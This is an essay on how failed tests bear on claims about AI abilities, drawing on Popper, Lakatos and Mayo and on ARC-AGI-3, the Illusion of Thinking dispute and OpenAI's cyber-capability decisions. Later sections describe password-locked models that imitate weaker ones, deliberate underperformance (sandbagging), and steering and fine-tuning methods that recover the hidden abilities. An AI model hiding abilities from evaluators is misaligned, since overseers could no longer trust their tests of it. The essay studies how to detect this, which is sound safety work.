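Popper says in a footnote to *Falsifiability* that Duhem rejected crucial experiments because he saw them as a way to verify theories, whereas Popper thought they could refute theories. But Duhem's argument applies to refutations too, and Popper concedes in the same chapter that it is always logically possible to rescue a theory. Whether a theory can be refuted therefore depends partly on what its supporters do when it fails a test, so Popper proposed rules for them. His main rule is that an added assumption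 must make the theory rule out more than it did before, but this can be hard to apply, as one of his own examples shows.

In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for an effect of the Earth's motion on the speed of light and found none. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that moving bodies shrink in the direction of motion by just enough to hide the effect. Popper cited this as an unsatisfactory rescue with no falsifiable consequences. He later admitted his mistake after the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that the hypothesis does have testable consequences, though fewer than Einstein's theory of relativity. Rescues can therefore be more or less ad hoc (made up only to save the theory), and finding out what a given rescue implies takes some work.

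The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed in 1970 that we judge a series of changes to a theory rather than a single version. A change is progressive if the new version predicts something the old one did not, and more so if the prediction comes true. If the changes only accommodate known results, the theory is degenerating.

Two attempts to rescue Newton's theory of gravity show the difference. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier blamed the assumption that astronomers knew of all the large planets. He calculated where another planet would have to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet, or several small bodies, closer to the Sun caused an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for decades without finding anything that could account for it, and in 1915 Einstein explained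 the anomaly with a new theory of gravity. Both proposals were reasonable when Le Verrier made them, because astronomers could use them to decide where to look.

An excuse for a failed test can likewise serve as a fallback prediction. If the excuse is true, an inspection should find the fault it names, so a competent inspection that finds nothing counts against the excuse and therefore against the ability.

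In the second row of the table, for example, the probability of the ability was 0.43 after the failure. Suppose that an inspection finds a fault 80% of the time when there is one, and never reports a fault that isn't there. If it finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.20. If it finds a fault, the probability returns to 0.60, its value before the test. It rises no higher because a broken test gives no evidence either way, so the defender still has to repair the fault and run the test again.

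"The prompt left out one of the puzzle's rules" is an explanation that can be checked, unlike "It was prompted badly", which identifies no specific fault. It predicts that adding the rule will raise the score, including on puzzles that nobody has given the model yet. This meets Popper's requirement, since the claim now rules out a low score with the corrected prompt, and Lakatos's, since a high score on new puzzles would be a new fact. If the score stays low and the defender then blames the prompt's tone, and after that its length, the claim is degenerating.

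### An excuse that inspection bore out

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player uses compared with people. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that publishes the games, normally gives every model the same minimal harness. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026.

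OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes Sol's low score to two faults in the harness. After every move, the harness discarded the private reasoning Sol had written before acting, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, a feature called compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol used about a sixth as many output tokens.

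OpenAI obviously benefits from a higher score, but it named faults that others could check, and the repair contained no information about the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize. Chollet ruled out any harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer. He thought it might be unfair for companies to use different settings, but found this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

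If the diagnosis was right, the same two settings should also help the next model. ARC Prize ran that comparison itself in September 2026, on unpublished games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves private reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
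|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings, but this hardly matters, because every score with the adapter is above 96%. Oddly, with the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. Perhaps a model that cannot reason privately puts more of its reasoning into visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps. If so, the notes from those runs should contain more reasoning, which someone with the records could check.

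OpenAI and ARC Prize describe the result differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates" the benchmark, leaving almost no room for a higher score, and that the two settings match real use and do not target the test. ARC Prize treats the harnesses as measuring different things. The Standard harness compares models under identical conditions and lets each model decide which notes to keep. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with this harness. The adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features that its developer built for it. ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

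The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system, not to the model alone. It also points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison, 62.7% against 7.8%, still shows a very large improvement.

These scores are all compatible. Astra's shortfall with the Standard harness is not evidence that its weights lack the ability to work out the games, because the same weights did so almost perfectly once the harness stopped discarding the model's reasoning. The shortfall does count against the claim that Astra can work them out equally well when it has to choose its own notes. Limited memory is part of the task that claim describes, so it does not excuse the shortfall, just as the lack of a book does not excuse failing a closed-book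 exam.

Some harnesses raise a score without supporting any claim about the model. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, used a hand-built harness and scored 97.1% on a familiar game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. If Opus 4.6 had failed the games only because it lacked a good harness, this one should have helped with the second game too. Most of the success on the first game presumably came from what the harness's designers knew about it.

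### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A dispute that began in June 2025 had a less clear outcome. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The team used four puzzles whose difficulty it could increase one step at a time.

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
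- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides along a row. With n of each colour this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues took 25 samples for each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to nearly zero. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, even though most were well below their output limits. The team concluded that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

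In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the tests. His strongest objection was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the models scored zero for not finding one. He cited a mathematical result from 2018, which can be checked by computer because six pairs and a boat have only 2¹³, or 8,192, arrangements across the two banks. In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases, explaining that with six or more pairs the puzzle needs a boat that holds four, which changes its structure. The objection was correct, so the results for six or more pairs are not evidence about the models' ability. But most of the models had already failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves.

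Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of space. He estimated 10 tokens per move, so a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 takes about 82,000, above the limit of 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the collapse came at around eight disks, where the list of moves needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models were choosing to stop early. Someone on Twitter had rerun the puzzle, and a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

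A model that stops early should leave a list of moves that is correct up to the point where it stops. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. With ten disks, it came within the first 100 or so of about 1,000. Stopping early may explain some of the failures, but it doesn't explain wrong moves so near the beginning.

Another possibility is that even a model that rarely makes mistakes will almost always make one in a long enough list. Lawsen calculated that at 99.99% accuracy per token, the chance of producing 10,000 tokens without an error is below 37%. Shojaee and colleagues replied by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, and its accuracy still collapsed. On eight disks it did worse than with ordinary sampling, which got 18.2% right. This shows that random sampling did not cause the collapse, but a model can still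 make mistakes when it always picks the most probable token.

A constant rate of slips does not fit the results well either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which takes 31 moves. If "nearly perfect" means 95%, the same rate of slips per move would give about 66% with eight disks, but almost none of the eight-disk solutions the model tried in its reasoning were correct. The model must have made more mistakes per move on the larger puzzle.

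Lawsen then asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy, though he says he could not afford enough trials for a reliable figure. This is good evidence that the models could state the method, but weak evidence that they could have carried it out, because standard programs for this puzzle probably appear in their training data, and writing a program is a different task from listing thousands of moves correctly. A more informative test would give a model a position from the middle of the puzzle and ask for the next ten moves. Ten moves are too few for the output limit to matter, so repeated errors would count against the ability to carry out the method.

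The objection about unsolvable puzzles has the best independent support, because it rests on mathematics that neither side produced. The evidence that models sometimes cut their answers short came from an outside rerun, but a very informal one. Apple's team ran the temperature test and Lawsen ran the test with programs, so each side was checking its own case. After these corrections, the failures with eight to ten disks still count against the claim that these models could reliably write out long solutions in 2025, but they are much weaker evidence of a fundamental barrier to reasoning.

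### Supplying the missing step

Shojaee and colleagues also tested the possible defense that the models could carry out a plan but had failed to find one. They put the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

Critics reasonably suggested that telling the models this famous algorithm didn't help because they had already memorized it. If so, giving them an algorithm for a less familiar puzzle should have helped. The team tried this with Checker Jumping, which seems to be less familiar to the models, and again found no meaningful improvement, which is evidence against the critics' explanation.

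The same method works for any task that has earlier steps. If someone blames a failure on an earlier step, a tester can supply the right answer to that step and see whether the model now succeeds. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, did this for 12 models that process images and video as well as text. They divided 10 tasks into 46 smaller ones, recorded which depended on which, and asked each question with the earlier answers missing, correct or wrong. If N is a model's accuracy without help and C is its accuracy with correct earlier answers, then

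share of errors removed = (C − N) / (1 − N).

| Kind of task | Accuracy without help | With correct earlier answers | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 59% | 80% | about half |
| Spatial | 56% | 67% | 25% |
| Temporal | 46% | 61% | 28% |
| Cognitive | 41% | 72% | 54% |

Without help, the models were least accurate on the cognitive tasks, which require reasoning. But over half of those errors disappeared when the models had the right information. So the excuse that a model can reason but misread the picture is often true. It is less often true for spatial and temporal tasks, where about three-quarters of the errors remained.

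A defender can also easily blame the wrong step, because an earlier step that the model does badly is not necessarily the one that caused the failure. Supplying the single most helpful answer gave 84% of the improvement from supplying all of them, but that answer rarely belonged to the model's weakest step. In the tasks with the most prerequisites, supplying the most helpful answer gave 76% of the full improvement, compared with only 36% for the answer to the weakest step.

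On cognitive tasks, 10 of the 12 models did better with wrong earlier answers than with none, so some of the benefit may come from seeing how the task divides into steps. A tester who supplies only correct answers would credit all of the benefit to their content. Comparing correct answers with wrong ones helps to separate the two effects, but the comparison is imperfect here because Hu and colleagues sometimes marked the correct answers on the image and gave the wrong ones only as text.

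Duhem's argument also applies to the errors that remain. Hu and colleagues treat them as a sign that the model lacks the ability itself, but their method supplies only the steps on their list, so the model might still be failing at a step nobody thought to include. A defender who believes this should name the step so that a tester can supply it too.

### Successes put down to memorisation

Sceptics can likewise explain away a success by saying that the model had seen the answer in training. This is sometimes true, and the possibility makes a success weaker evidence of the ability. Suppose that the probability that the model has the ability again starts at 0.6, that a model with the ability always succeeds, and that a model without it succeeds from memory with probability m. After a success, the probability that the model has the ability is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4m), which is 0.94 if m is 0.1 but only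 0.75 if m is 0.5. A sceptic who raises m after seeing the success, without finding any sign of memorisation, is making the same mistake as a defender who decides that the test was bad only after the model fails it.

If a model memorised the answers, the questions or very similar ones should be in its training data, and its score should fall on comparable questions written after that data was collected. Shojaee and colleagues found a possible sign of memorisation in the AIME mathematics contest. The models they tested did worse on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one, although people did better. The rise in human scores suggests that the newer problems were not harder, which makes memorisation a more plausible explanation, though two contests are a small sample.

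Shojaee and colleagues' explanation of the River Crossing results is weaker. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete the 31 moves for five disks in the Tower of Hanoi but got only about four moves into an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. They suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web, so few were in the model's training data. That may be right, but they inferred the scarcity from the failure instead of measuring it, which is no better than inferring a bad prompt from a wrong answer. Someone could test the explanation by counting how often each puzzle appears in the data of a model whose training data is public, or by giving a model a new puzzle that has the same structure as the Tower of Hanoi but an unfamiliar description.

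OpenAI tested Astra more directly with ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100% and Sol scored 78.5%. Because the models' training data might have included old vulnerabilities, OpenAI built a second test from vulnerabilities dating from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on that test and Sol scored 5.5%. The Next Web reports that OpenAI later raised Sol's score to 11.5%, then said it was looking into reversing the change.

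The drop from 100% to 39.0% is some evidence of memorisation, although the new vulnerabilities may also have been harder to exploit. But memory of particular vulnerabilities can't easily explain the 39.0%, or the two previously unknown vulnerabilities that OpenAI says Astra found and used during the test. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, so it would be worth having someone outside the company repeat it.

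A sceptic might answer that Astra had probably seen something similar. If "similar" is defined loosely enough, this is true of every success, by people as well as models, so the objection is no more testable than the claim that some better prompt would have worked. To make it testable, the sceptic has to say beforehand which new problems would be different enough, and accept that the model has the ability if it solves them.

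## How much a fruitless search for an ability proves

The more likely a search was to find an ability if the model had it, the more a fruitless search proves. Testers can try to estimate that likelihood. Even after they fix every fault they can find in a test and try many new prompts without success, an untried prompt might still work. But people often conclude from a long search that something isn't there, and they are often right.

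### Tests that would have found the ability

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher Deborah Mayo builds a theory of evidence on the idea of severe tests. She counts a claim as severely tested to the extent that it has passed a test that probably would have found flaws in it if there were any. She says that Popper promoted this idea but never worked it out fully. The claim that a model cannot do a task would be refuted by a success, so a failed search supports the claim only to the extent that the search would probably have succeeded if the model could do the task.

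A fruitless search is better evidence that a model lacks an ability when the search is more severe, meaning more likely to find the ability if it exists. Finding no misprints in two pages of a long book is very poor evidence that the book contains none, but the evidence is much better if the reader checks every page and usually catches nine misprints out of ten. Effort is a poor measure of severity, although *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) reports a common view that the claim "this model cannot do X" is "only as good as the effort spent asking". Running the same prompt a million times at temperature zero takes a lot of computing and is hardly more likely to succeed than running it once.

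Mayo also distinguishes probable claims from well-tested ones. For example, it is almost certain that no prompt will get a language model to predict every future lottery, but a hundred failed prompts would add very little to that certainty.

The severity of a test depends on how probable its result would be if the claim were false, and *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) objects that Mayo gives no general way to calculate this probability. The objection matters here because a claim that a model can't do a task can be false in very different ways. Almost any search would find an ability that appears with half of all sensible prompts, but almost none would find one that appears only with a single strange 40-token string. Testers therefore have to say what kind of ability their search would have found. A failed search can be a severe test of "this model won't do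 the task for a skilled person who spends a week on it", but hardly ever of "no prompt will work".

A test can also be severe for one claim without being severe for its opposite. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) presents a test of whether an algorithm predicts its intended outcome better than a forbidden one, such as an applicant's race. The test rarely passes a bad algorithm, so a pass is good evidence. But it can fail good algorithms, and Coston treats a failure as inconclusive. Elicitation often has the same imbalance. If the grader is very strict, a model's success is convincing evidence of the ability, but a failure is weaker evidence that the ability is missing.

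### What 300 failures rule out

Suppose a model fails 300 independent trials of a task, all with the same prompt, settings and harness. If its true success rate under those conditions is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1% this is 4.9%, so a model with a success rate of 1% or more would succeed at least once in 95% or more of such experiments. The result therefore puts an upper bound of about 1% on the success rate, with 95% confidence. The 95% is how often the method gives a correct bound, not the probability that this model's rate is below 1%, which also depends on what the testers knew beforehand.

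For n failures and no successes, the bound is close to 3/n.

| Failures, with no successes | Upper bound on the success rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to tests for harmful outputs. If a model produces harmful outputs in 1% of trials, testers need 299 trials to keep the risk of seeing none below 5%. The benchmark AdvBench has more than enough prompts for this, with 520. But if a harmful output appears once in 100,000 trials, testers would need about 300,000. Kaur concludes that for very rare outputs, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

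One harmful output in 520 trials is evidence that a model's rate of harmful outputs is below 1%, since a 1% rate would produce about five on average. It also proves that the model can produce such an output, so a low success rate doesn't show an inability.

The bound also applies only to the prompt and harness tested. Testers can miss an ability through sampling error, when their conditions would occasionally produce a success but didn't in the samples they drew, or through search error, when they test the wrong conditions. Drawing more samples reduces only sampling error. The table compares two ways to use 300 trials to look for an ability that is hard to find.

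| How the ability shows itself | Chance of finding it with 300 samples from one prompt | Chance with one sample from each of 300 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Every time, but with only 1% of prompts | 1% | 95% |
| 1% of the time, with every prompt | 95% | 95% |

The right-hand column assumes that testers draw their prompts at random from all those they might have written. In practice, 300 prompts from one team tend to resemble each other, so if only 1% of prompts work, the team's chance of finding one is between 1% and 95%. A search can also miss an ability because of the harness. More runs of GPT-6 Astra in ARC Prize's Standard harness would have measured its score there more precisely, but would not have shown that it could score 99.9% in another harness.

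### From a failed search to a probability

Let d be the detection rate, the chance that a search finds the ability if the model has it. If the search never reports an ability the model lacks, a failed search multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 1 − d, by the same reasoning as for a single failed test.

If 100 of 200 models have an ability and a search for it has a detection rate of 60%, the search finds the ability in 60 models and misses it in 40. It also finds nothing in the 100 models that lack the ability, so 40 of the 140 fruitless searches, or 29%, involve a model that has it. With a detection rate of 95%, the search misses only five models, and the share falls to 5 of 105, or 5%.

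| Detection rate | Probability after failure, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4% | 29% | 78% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 5% | 31% |

Two people can therefore accept the same test and still disagree about whether the model has the ability, because they started with different beliefs. Someone who was 90% sure the model had the ability can reasonably still think there is a 31% chance that it does after a very good search has failed to find it.

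Several mediocre searches can replace one good one if they are independent. If each search had a 60% chance of finding the ability if it existed, three independent failures lower the probability that it exists from 50% to 6%. But a team that repeats its own search will probably overlook the same things again.

The calculation changes if a search can succeed on a model that lacks the ability, for instance because fine-tuning teaches it. Kaur uses two success rates, q₁ for models that fit the worrying hypothesis and q₀ for models that don't. A failed search multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). With q₁ = 90% and q₀ = 10%, this factor is one ninth. With q₁ = 90% and q₀ = 85%, it is two thirds, so the failure is weak evidence against the hypothesis. Kaur concludes that testers should judge a method by how well it separates the two kinds of model, not by a high success rate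 alone.

### Planting abilities to test the search

Researchers can test an elicitation method on a planted ability, one they have put into a model and hidden. Because they know the ability is there, a failure to find it must be due to the search. Airport security services test their screeners in much the same way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans and counting how many the screeners catch.

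In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to bring the ability out without the password. Performance with the password showed how much there was to recover. They used a toy task and four other kinds of problem.

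| Task | Problems | Model with the planted ability | Weaker model it imitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek Coder, 7 billion parameters | Pythia, 1 billion |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | DeepSeek Math, 7 billion | Pythia, 1 billion |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek Coder, 7 billion | Pythia, 1 billion |
| Multiple-choice questions | 15,439 | Mistral, 7 billion | Pythia, 7 billion |

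Fine-tuning on good worked solutions was very effective. When the answers were long, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Training on one subject also brought out the ability in others, even when each subject had its own password. Only the explanations of errors stayed well below the level reached with the password.

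Lower-quality examples gave worse results. When the solutions came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, performance ended up between Llama's level and the level with the password, and more examples did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested its Claude 3 model for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude. They say their finding weakens the conclusions such tests can support.

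They also tried reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and no examples. This recovered most of the ability to write code and explain errors, but did worse in mathematics. The one-billion-parameter Pythia model was so bad at mathematics that a model imitating it rarely produced a correct solution to reward. A failed search by reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability when the model hardly ever succeeds at the start.

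Greenblatt and colleagues did not test clever prompting, and said their models were poorly suited to such a test because nobody had trained them to resist it. Hofstätter and colleagues did test prompting in *The Elicitation Game*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, describe that study as a comparison of prompting, steering and fine-tuning on models with planted abilities. Some of these models had only a password lock, while others also had "circuit-breaking", which diverts the model's internal computation each time it processes text. On multiple-choice questions, prompting and fine-tuning brought out the abilities and steering failed. On code, only fine-tuning worked, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

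A failed search by prompting alone would therefore have been reasonable evidence against the multiple-choice ability but weak evidence against the ability to write code. Fine-tuning has found hidden abilities more reliably, but an ordinary model has no password that could confirm the ability was there before the training.

### A method that failed until someone changed it

Le and colleagues revisited the finding that steering fails. Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount to the numbers inside a model. Their method, reference-grafting, sets one combination of those numbers to the value it has when the model shows the ability. In a small Qwen model, this value was about −28 when the ability was locked and +68 with the password. As they raised the value from −28, accuracy stayed low until about 60% of the way to +68, then jumped. Setting the value to zero covers less than a third of that distance,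 which explains why doing so recovered only 26% of the lost performance.

They measured success as

share recovered = (accuracy after elicitation − accuracy when locked) / (accuracy with the password − accuracy when locked).

On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, grafting recovered 94% to 101%, about as much as fine-tuning. On models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, it recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral 7B but only 44% for Gemma 2 9B. It did not restore coherent text in a model with circuit-breaking.

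A detection rate applies only to an exact procedure used on an ability hidden in a particular way, so "steering" as a whole has no single rate. A tester who steered a locked model in 2025 and got nothing would have had almost no evidence that the model lacked the ability, because the ability was there and a different kind of steering later brought it out.

The figure of 94% to 101% also overstates what a tester without the password could expect. To find the right value, Le and colleagues needed examples of the model showing the ability, although two to five pairs were enough. They could fit the method on school science questions and use it to bring out hazardous knowledge, but only when the same kind of training had hidden both. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) rely on a similar comparison in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional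 networks*. They looked for attention heads, components that carry information between parts of a text, whose activity changed when a prompt lowered the model's scores. Switching some of these off recovered more performance than switching off random heads in all four models tested, though the size of the gain varied. This method also requires a condition in which the model already performs well, and a tester looking for an unseen ability doesn't have one.

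A test that plants a secret in a model can also make the search method look better than it is. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that gives hints about a secret word without saying it. A tester can sometimes guess the word from the hints, so a correct answer doesn't always show that the elicitation method extracted hidden knowledge from the model.

### Estimating the detection rate

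The share of performance recovered from a model is not a detection rate. To estimate d, researchers would have to plant abilities in many models, mix in some models with nothing planted, and give them all to testers who don't know which is which. The testers would use the same budget as in the real search. The share of planted abilities they found would estimate q₁, and the share of false reports would estimate q₀.

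Estimating the detection rate d precisely takes many models. If testers find 19 of 20 planted abilities, the best estimate of d is 95%, but at 95% confidence it could be as low as 78%. If a model was thought 50% likely to have an ability, a failed search lowers that probability to 5% when d is 95%, but only to 18% when d is 78%. To show with the same confidence that d is at least 95%, testers would have to find 59 out of 59 planted abilities. Even if Le and colleagues had been searching blind, eleven successes out of eleven would show only that d was at least 76%, and only for that kind of password lock.

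### Do natural abilities behave like planted ones?

Greenblatt and colleagues list several reasons why natural abilities may be harder to bring out than the ones they hid behind passwords. A password-locked model can follow the simple rule of doing well when the password is there and badly when it isn't, while a natural ability may depend on the context in more complicated ways. Their models had also just had extra training in the task, which may have made the ability easier to bring out. Even the poor answers imitated good ones, so reinforcement learning had something to reward.

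One of their experiments supports this worry. They trained tiny models with the lock in place from the start, instead of teaching the task first and adding the lock afterwards. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples. The number was still small, but the increase suggests that planting an ability by fine-tuning makes it easier to find.

For prompting, the difference may go the other way, and a method that does badly on locked models might do quite well on natural abilities. Nobody is likely to guess a locked model's random password, but a few ordinary sentences changed how GPT-3 handled nonsense questions. *Frontier Lag* cites Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, as observing that models which fail without tools or examples often succeed with better elicitation.

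A less artificial test uses models that were restricted for reasons unrelated to research. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tries prompting, fine-tuning and steering on censored Chinese models. The drawback is that researchers have to establish independently what each model knows.

Testers may doubt that natural abilities behave like planted ones, and they can include that doubt in the calculation. Suppose a search finds 95% of planted abilities. The testers think there is a 70% chance that a natural ability would behave like those, and that otherwise the search would have only a 20% chance of finding it. The overall detection rate is then 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 20%, or 72.5%. If the testers began with even odds that the ability exists, a failed search lowers the probability to 22%, compared with 5% if they had used the 95% rate alone.

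### Redwood's conditions for an upper bound

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out what would justify treating a failed search as an upper limit on a model's performance. It asks how well a model could do in a particular deployment, which is a narrower question than how well it could do under any conditions.

A red team, a group playing the attackers, can set an upper limit on what real attackers could get a model to do if it is at least as capable as they are. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber all the likely lone terrorists combined and be more skilled. But no team can represent the whole machine-learning research community. Developers can repeat the tests as methods improve if they keep the model on their own servers, but not if anyone can download it.

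A harder problem is that the model may do better in use than in the test, because real inputs bring out abilities that the test did not. Developers can try to prevent this by fine-tuning the model on similar tasks before the test. Redwood argues that the resulting score is an upper limit if three conditions hold: whatever holds the model back in the test also holds it back on the training tasks, the training penalises it, and the training removes it.

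Any of these conditions can fail. If developers have ten dangerous tasks and use five for training, training won't remove an obstacle that affects only one of the other five. The training signal fails when people can't demonstrate or recognise the best the model could do. Redwood notes that AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as people did, so training them to work like people might make them worse. Training on only a few examples may also fail to remove the obstacle. A model might also do badly on purpose, which would make its failures weaker evidence about what it can do.

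Redwood nevertheless thinks theory can reduce the evidence needed. If the obstacle is simple, a little training should remove it whatever its cause, and tests on a few very different planted abilities could support that prediction. The long-answer results fit the prediction well, but the multiple-choice results fit it less well because they required a few hundred examples. This argument is better than a list of failed prompts because critics can challenge each condition separately. But planted abilities can test recovery only up to a level that researchers already know how to observe, so they can't check the search against an ability that no known method can bring out.

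### When a developer "cannot rule out" an ability

OpenAI faced this problem a few weeks before releasing Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

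Taken literally, "we cannot rule it out" describes the evidence, and it would be true whether or not Astra had the ability. If ruling out an ability means showing that no possible prompt would elicit it, the statement is also true of every model. But OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower "High" level, so it must have been using a weaker standard, under which limited performance in tests was enough to rule the ability out. The new information in August was that Astra had done too well in tests for OpenAI to rule it out by that standard.

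Read this way, the statement could be wrong, since a severe test that OpenAI had already run and Astra had failed would contradict it. But without a number, the statement is of little use to outsiders. OpenAI did not say whether it thought the probability was 2% or 60%, or how likely its tests would have been to find the ability.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company had concluded from further tests that Astra met the threshold. In tests led by experts, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

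These successes prove what Astra could do to those systems. The threshold refers to "many" systems, and the examples OpenAI described involve browser software and one operating system, so OpenAI still had to generalise somewhat to reach its conclusion. The September finding also doesn't show that the August statement was a good forecast, because OpenAI wasn't making a prediction. It said it could not rule the ability out, which would have been just as true if the later tests had found nothing.

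The phrase also shifts the burden of proof. A model can be treated as safe until someone shows it is dangerous, or as dangerous until someone shows it is safe. OpenAI applied the second rule once Astra's results were strong enough. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

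There are good reasons to put this burden on the developer. It has the model, can test it without safeguards, and profits from releasing it, whereas outsiders usually see only what it lets them see. But the developer must be able to meet the burden. No developer can show that a model would fail with every possible prompt, so a rule requiring this would forbid every release. Kaur draws a comparison with medicine, where regulators came to require trials large enough to detect the harms in question and let companies claim only as much as a trial could support. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to show that its search detects a high proportion of planted abilities chosen by someone else.

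Acting before the question is settled can be reasonable because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let q be the probability that the model has the ability, L the harm from releasing it without extra safeguards if it does, and c the cost of the safeguards and the delay. If the safeguards would prevent the harm, they are worth having when

q × L > c, or q > c/L.

If the harm would be 100 times as bad as the delay, precautions are justified whenever q, the probability that the model has the ability, is above 1%. Starting from even odds, a failed search with a detection rate of 95% lowers q to about 5%, which is still too high to go ahead. Getting q down to 1% would take a detection rate of about 99%. If the harm would be only ten times as bad as the delay, the limit is 10%, and the failed search with the 95% detection rate would be enough to go ahead. "We cannot rule it out" is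 therefore not a sufficient reason for precautions, since it specifies neither the probability nor how bad the harm would be compared with the delay.

OpenAI's first steps in August were also fairly easy to reverse. It tightened security around Astra, paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter rules, and added monitoring. If later tests had shown that Astra fell well short of the threshold, the company would have lost some weeks of work. Waiting also gave it time to run those tests. A company can still test a model after releasing it, but by then it may be too late to prevent harm.

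## Whether a latent ability can be found before it shows

Before releasing a model, its developer would like to know about abilities that no test has yet brought out. A short argument seems to show that nobody can know about them in time:

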